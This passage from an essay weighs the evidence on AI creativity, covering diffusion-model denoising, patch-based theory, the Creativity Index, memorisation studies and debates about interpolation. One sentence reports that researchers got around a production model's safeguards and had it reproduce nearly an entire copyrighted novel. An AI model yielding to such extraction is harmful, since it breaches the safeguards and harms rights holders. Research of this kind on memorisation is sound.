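Presentation can also make a machine seem more creative. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson (2024) give that name to situations in which people perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. Drawing on a study of AICAN, a system that generates art, they argue that the effect depends partly on the setting in which people see the work. Visitors who see a picture on a gallery wall, for example, may look for an artist behind it. Unlabelled comparisons are therefore better evidence about the work itself than labelled ones, which are evidence about the audience.

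In a 2022 survey, Caterina Moruzzi studied what people think of the systems instead of their products, and found that people who see more agency in a system also tend to see more creativity in it. That fits the intentional agency condition as an account of how people talk. But the correlation doesn't show which judgment comes first, since people may credit a system with agency because its work impresses them. A shared impression also doesn't establish that the system has either quality.

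Pearson and colleagues counted uses of the phrase "creative AI" as a sign of ordinary usage. In Google's collection of books, use of the phrase rose sharply from about 2017. They compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Its use also rose recently in a collection of online news. They accept that the counts are not proof, partly because writers who call AI creative may not have thought about it carefully.

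Another weakness of the counts is that writing about AI of every kind grew quickly in those years, so almost any phrase containing "AI" would have become more common. It would be more informative to divide the uses of "creative AI" by all mentions of AI, and then have readers sort a sample of those uses into ones that affirm the idea and ones that don't. Both published counts also stop in 2022, just as ChatGPT was giving most people their first chance to ask a machine to write a poem, so newer data are needed.

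## Comparisons of generated work with the training data

Judges can say whether a poem or picture seems new to them, but they haven't seen everything the model trained on. A sceptic can therefore accept their ratings and still say that the model only rearranged what people gave it. Researchers can test this by comparing the output with the training data. For image generators, at least small ones, they can also work out how the model produces a new picture.

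### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Training goes like this:

1. The training program takes a picture and adds random noise to every pixel.
2. The network receives the noisy picture and estimates the clean one.
3. The program measures the squared difference between the estimate and the original, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
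4. It repeats this with many pictures and many amounts of noise, from a faint grain to static that hides the picture completely.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure static. The network estimates a clean picture, the program moves the static a small step towards that estimate, and the network estimates again at a slightly lower noise level. After a few dozen steps, a clean picture remains. In most commercial generators, the network also receives the user's prompt.

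A noisy picture could have come from any of several training pictures. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source. If y is the noisy picture, x₁, x₂ and so on are the training pictures, and σ is the amount of noise, the ideal denoiser is

D(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|y − xⱼ|²/2σ²)

Here |y − xᵢ|² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels. Suppose the training data contains only two one-pixel pictures, a black one with the value −1 and a white one with the value 1. The table shows the ideal estimate for a noisy pixel with the value 0.5.

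| Amount of noise (σ) | Weight on white | Weight on black | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When there is a lot of noise, the estimate is mid-grey. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to the closer picture, so the pixel ends up white, or black if it started on the dark side, but never grey. Likewise, with a million photographs, a perfectly trained network would turn any static into one of its training pictures. A diffusion model can therefore produce something new only if it falls short of the objective its designers set.

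### Pictures made of patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explained how a diffusion model that falls short of its training objective can produce sensible new pictures instead of a mess. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. Such a network bases its estimate for each pixel mainly on nearby pixels and treats a patch in much the same way wherever it lies.

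Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate under these two limits. Their formula resembles the one above but compares small patches instead of whole pictures. For each pixel, it averages the centre pixels of all the patches in the training set, giving more weight to patches that resemble the pixel's surroundings. Different parts of the picture can therefore end up matching patches from different training pictures. Ignoring position alone would only let a network shift whole training pictures sideways or up and down, while looking only at small patches would let it mix patches but not move them from their original positions.

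In the simplest example, the training set is one all-black and one all-white picture, and the patches are three pixels square. Each pixel in a finished picture is black or white, matching the majority colour of the patch around it. A lone black dot on white would break this rule, but a black band two pixels wide would not. A picture 32 pixels wide has room for 16 such bands, each black or white, so the rule allows 2^16 = 65,536 pictures of this kind alone, only two of which are in the training set.

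To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on four collections of small pictures, then gave each network and the formula the same static. The table shows how well the formula predicted the pixels of the network's picture, as a median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the same measure for the ideal denoiser, which can only copy. All the figures are for the simpler of their two network designs.

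| Training pictures | Patch formula | Ideal denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The networks sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula predicted this mistake, producing the same extra leg from the same static. In the last steps the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one leg doesn't depend on how many others there are.

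The match is impressive, but Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size at each step from the trained network because they could not predict it. The pictures were also very small. Larger generators usually contain attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect each other. On a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the formula's r² fell to 0.77, while the ideal denoiser's was 0.48. That network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave only a jumble of patches, so the theory explains less about how commercial generators keep a picture coherent. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that an architecture only limits what a network can learn, and that the training procedure selects one possibility within those limits.

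The charge that image generators recombine their training data is close to literally true of small convolutional networks, though the pictures they produce are still new. The patches come from the training pictures, random static determines which patches go where, and engineers supplied the design that keeps the network from merely copying. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, if it is creativity at all.

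### Two networks, one new face

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested for copying by training two networks of the same design on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then having both generate images from the same random noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks produced near-copies of their training photographs. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any photograph in either set.

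This is strong evidence against copying, because the networks had no training photographs in common. It also suggests that the new pictures are more than failed reproductions, since random errors would differ between the two networks. Both must have learned something about faces in general. But the result doesn't make either network look much like an individual artist. Two painters who had studied different portraits would probably paint different faces, whereas the choice of photographs hardly affected what these networks produced.

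A model trained on a huge collection can still copy from it. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. They used the captions as prompts to generate 175 million pictures and found about 100 close copies. That rate is very low, even though they looked where copying was most likely. Anyone who claims that a particular picture is original still has to check it against the training data.

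### Rebuilding a passage from the web

Text is easier to compare with its sources, because a program can search for exact runs of words. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, used this to define a Creativity Index, which measures how much of a passage someone could *not* rebuild from snippets of existing web text. For a given length L, the program finds every run of L or more words that also appears on the web. Then

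uniqueness(L) = words outside all such runs / all words in the passage

and the index adds up the uniqueness over a range of lengths. Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together on some web page, and no other run of five or more words does. The uniqueness is 0.4 at lengths five and six, and 1 at length seven. An index covering just these three lengths would be 1.8 out of a possible 3.

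Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for matches with passages by professional writers and by five language models, including ChatGPT. They first removed copies and quotations of the human texts from the documents. Passages with fewer matches scored higher on their index. The writers' index was 52% higher than the models' for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Training models on people's preferences, the usual last stage in making a chatbot, lowered their index by 30%, but by only 9% when close paraphrases also counted as matches. This training therefore seems to have affected the wording more than the content.

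The gap is large, but it is one of degree. Parts of the human passages can also be rebuilt from text on the web, and the index varied between human authors, with *The Hunger Games* scoring 35% higher than *Twilight*. A match doesn't prove copying, since many people independently write the same common phrases. All of these models are now old, and for some of them Lu and colleagues could not search all the training data. For GPT-4, which trained on later and partly private text, they instead searched text written by three other language models. Human writers scored 30% higher on that comparison, but this shows only that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' writing more than human writing does.

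A more basic problem is that new wording can be nonsense. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions from *New Yorker* fiction and from passages by language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to meet these criteria, but about 91% of the rarest quarter still failed. For example, GPT-5 described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which is new but didn't make sense to a rater. A rater judged "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, although its wording is quite ordinary.

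The writers judged only 7% of all the expressions they rated to be original, which makes the 91% less striking. Rare wording is still a poor substitute for a reader's judgment. In a small follow-up with ten passages, the odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors.

*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines originality and quality by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The paper compares the output of open models with their training data, which avoids Lu's problem with private text. It checks runs of four to six words, because nearly all shorter runs in the output also appear in the training data, and almost none of the longer ones do. So these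 models build their text from familiar phrases but rarely copy whole sentences.

### What a language model stores

Langland-Hassan answers the charge of cutting and pasting by arguing that GPT-4's memory contains "literally no saved bits of text", only statistical relationships between words. He is right that a network contains no files, but he goes too far in concluding that it has no word-for-word texts to reproduce. Statistical relationships can be precise enough to regenerate a passage exactly, just as a pianist can play a sonata from memory without a score in her head.

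Researchers have found many passages in generated text that match the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they continued it word for word. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and models were much more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the data.

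Language models can also reproduce books from their training data. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the books they tested. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, got around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and had it reproduce about 96% of the same novel nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

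But a model can't store everything this way. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is over 200 tokens per weight, so it has to compress most of its training data. Because of such compression, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. Langland-Hassan replies that GPT-4 can solve puzzles that were not in its training data, which a blurry copy could not do. This is a good reply if the puzzles really are new, which is harder to establish when the model may have memorised the test. Compression and understanding are also less opposed than Chiang implies, because the rule for addition takes up less space than a long list of sums.

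### Small tasks that need a plan

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can search all of its training data. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* by inventing small tasks and writing every training example themselves. In one task, a model learns a set of made-up parents and children. It then has to name two children, followed by the parent they share, in a combination not among its examples. The model needs to choose the parent before it writes the first child. In another task, the model lists links that must form a closed circle. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data.

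Models trained the usual way, to predict one token at a time, copied more of their training examples and found fewer new answers than models trained to predict several tokens at once. Text diffusion models also did better. Putting a string of random characters before each example helped too, apparently because it let the model vary its whole plan rather than one word at a time.

The tasks are far simpler than writing a story, and the largest model had only about 2 billion parameters. But the comparison is unusually clean, and it suggests that some of the copying comes from the learning rule, which people chose and could change, rather than from neural networks themselves.

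### Filling gaps and opening new directions

Many sceptics accept that models produce new combinations, but say that networks only interpolate, filling the gaps between their training examples. Budd and Scarfe (2026) develop this argument in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, drawing on interviews with Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who studies how new ideas arise. They argue that training rewards a model for reproducing its data, so any novelty is an accident that occurs because the model can't store all of that data. They compare this to trying and failing to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory, which would technically produce a new book. They also argue that a model can't extend the ideas it borrows into unfamiliar territory because it doesn't understand how those ideas developed. Stanley says that a chatbot's bedtime story is new but won't start a new genre.

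Taken literally, the claim about interpolation is false. A point between two pictures is a blend of them, and every blend of an all-black and an all-white picture is a uniform grey. The pictures with black and white bands are not blends, so even that tiny system produces pictures that do not lie between its examples. More generally, Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, as pictures do, a new example almost never lies among the blends of the old ones.

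Defenders of the argument could say they mean blends of learned patterns, not of pixels. But unless they specify in advance which outputs would count as more than a blend, no output could prove them wrong, and the same description would fit most human work. The comparison with *The Lord of the Rings* is also weaker than it looks. Two people trying to write out different novels from memory would not both end up writing the same third novel, but Kadkhodaie's two networks did something like that with faces.

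Stanley's best evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website he launched in 2007. Visitors picked pictures they liked, small networks produced variations on them, and other visitors continued from the results. One line of pictures led to a skull, though nobody had been aiming for one. Changing a single number in the network that draws the skull can open its mouth or close an eye. When Stanley and his colleagues used ordinary training to make the same type of network draw the same skull, the picture was almost identical, but the network did not represent its parts separately. This suggests that how a network reaches a result affects what it can do next. The comparison is weak evidence about language models because each of these networks learned a single picture, while a language model has to find patterns that fit billions of sentences. People also made all the choices on Picbreeder, so its open-ended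 search depended on human taste.

In *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed calling a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if later products become harder to predict from what the observer knows at a given time, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. Television static is not learnable because watching it doesn't help a viewer predict what comes next, and a clock is not novel because it is predictable from the start. By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who learned from its games and still met new strategies.

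Budd and Scarfe accept this and grant that AlphaZero had no human ideas to recombine. They also accept that AlphaEvolve found new mathematics, but they attribute this to the outside program that checks its proposals. Their claim is therefore about language models working without such a check. In January 2026 they could still quote the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that these models had told mathematicians nothing profound they didn't already know. The proofs that followed later that year make that hard to maintain. Lean checked several of them, which Budd and Scarfe could cite in their defence, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof and does not help find one.

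None of this shows that a language model has been transformationally creative. A program can count new combinations, but people have to judge whether a work has changed its conceptual space, usually years later, once they see what others have built on it. The definition of open-endedness doesn't solve this problem, since a system could keep surprising an observer within a single style.

One possible test is to train a model only on text from before a known breakthrough. Kekulé published his ring structure for benzene in 1865, so researchers could train a model on earlier chemistry texts, give it the experimental facts, and see whether it proposes a ring. They would have to word the question without hinting at the answer, and search the training text for any earlier suggestion of a ring. Success would be good evidence of transformational creativity. Failure would be weaker evidence against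 it, because chemists had written so little by then that the model might be too weak to do chemistry.
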